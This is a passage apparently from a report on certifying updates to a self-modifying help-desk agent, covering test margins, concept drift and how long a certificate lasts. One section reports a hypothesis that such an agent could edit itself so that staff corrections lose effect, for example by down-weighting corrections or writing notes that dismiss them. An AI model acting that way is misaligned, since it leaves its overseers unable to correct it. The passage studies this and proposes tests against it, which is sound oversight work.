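The theorem matters more for agents that can add memory, code or tools without limit, because nothing then bounds the family of possible versions. Even for these agents, testing one frozen candidate on fresh tickets keeps the 3.9-point margin, however many versions the agent could have reached. The family's capacity matters when the company reuses tickets or relies on the agent's training score. The theorem also assumes independent examples from one fixed population, so it doesn't cover customers who change their behaviour in response to an update.

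### Editing away the ability to be corrected

A candidate could pass a test on new tickets and still be harder to correct afterwards. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that current tests examine what an agent does now, but not whether people will still be able to change it later. They call an agent teachable if, after any series of permitted changes to itself, it can still take in corrections and apply them to new cases.

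In their simplest example, an agent learns from its task reward and from human corrections, and its changes to itself gradually reduce the weight on corrections. Suppose the weight halves with each weekly update. After six updates, a correction has 1/64 of its original effect, while the agent's replies to ordinary tickets may look as good as ever. A gate could even favour such changes. If staff keep telling the agent to look up orders before refunding, and the lookups leave some tickets unsolved, a version that ignores this correction will score higher on solved tickets.

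The agent might also apply a correction too narrowly. If staff correct 20 wrong kettle refunds, an agent with plenty of memory can store 20 exceptions and keep making the same mistake with toasters. Wang and colleagues connect this to capacity, since a more flexible agent needs more corrections before it has to learn the general rule.

They offer this as a hypothesis about self-modifying agents, supported by theory and a small synthetic study, and don't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems. Whether optimisation would push an agent in this direction depends on how the company scores the agent. If ignored corrections count as failures, much of the pressure disappears.

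Forbidding changes to the learning rule, as the help desk's permission does, would stop the agent from directly reducing the weight on corrections. But an agent can lose its ability to learn even when its learning rule never changes, as the simulated swimming robot did. Wang and colleagues cite research on this "loss of plasticity" in ordinary neural networks. In their view, self-modification adds the danger that the agent will choose changes that reduce its ability to learn, and that these losses will compound.

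The agent can also change the material that a fixed rule operates on. The help desk's agent may write a note that reads "staff corrections about refunds usually concern exceptional cases". The code that turns experience into notes has not changed, but the agent now reads each correction in light of that note. It could also fill all 30 of its permitted notes with product faults, leaving no space for corrections. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving some capacity for future corrections, which at the help desk could mean keeping five notes that only staff may write.

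Fixing the learning rule is therefore worth doing, but the company also needs to test whether corrections still work. Wang and colleagues propose giving the agent a batch of corrections and measuring how much it changes. The help desk could give copies of the candidate and the release version the same 20 corrections, then test both on 100 related tickets that the corrections didn't mention. If the release version improves on 60 of them and the candidate on 15, the company should reject the candidate even if it solves more tickets today. Comparing with the release version instead of the incumbent would catch a slow decline. The test covers only the kinds of correction someone thought to try. It should also include false corrections from customers posing as staff, since an agent that accepts every correction is easy to manipulate.

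### Change that the agent did not cause

Tickets also change for outside reasons, such as the carrier's strike. Statisticians call this change concept drift, whatever its cause, and Perdomo and colleagues treat change caused by the agent as a special case. Smaller updates limit only the change that the agent causes, so they don't help with a strike.

A company that knows how fast its tickets can change can calculate how long a certificate lasts. Suppose a test shows that the candidate's rate of harmful errors is below 1.05%, and at most 0.2% of tickets change in kind each week. In the worst case, every changed ticket leads to a harmful error, so the limit rises by 0.2 percentage points a week. It reaches 1.85% after four weeks and exceeds the 2% tolerance in the fifth. The calculation depends on the 0.2% figure, which the company can estimate from past tickets but can't guarantee.

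Sengupta instead uses a test for trends. The test fits a flat line to the incumbent's past scores and measures each score's distance from it. It then randomly flips the signs of these distances many times and checks whether the actual slope, up or down, is steeper than the random ones. If it is, the gate widens its confidence margin. The method comes from work on changes that the agent doesn't cause, and Sengupta considers it only a cautious rule of thumb when the agent's own updates cause the change. One of his controllers waits for 12 observations before looking for a trend. At a help desk that records one average a week, that would take twelve weeks, and a sudden change such as a strike would be over by then.

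The amount of data also limits how accurately any agent can track a changing quantity. Suppose the incumbent's true solve rate falls by half a point a week, and the company estimates it from recent tickets. One week's tickets give a typical sampling error of about 1.3 points and are on average half a week old, which adds about 0.25 points of error from lag. Four weeks' tickets cut the sampling error to 0.6 points but raise the lag error to 1 point. The combined error is smallest, at about 1.4 points, with about two weeks' tickets. If the rate fell eight times as fast, the smallest combined error would be twice as large. The company can't get below this limit by reweighting old tickets unless it knows something about how conditions change, for example that December resembles last December.

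After an abrupt change, old tickets may be useless for judging an update. The exact test for harmful errors needs at least 149 new tickets, which take about a day to arrive, so the help desk can't certify any update for the new conditions sooner than that, however quickly the agent learns. If conditions changed that much every day, each certificate would be out of date by the time the company had enough tickets to issue it.
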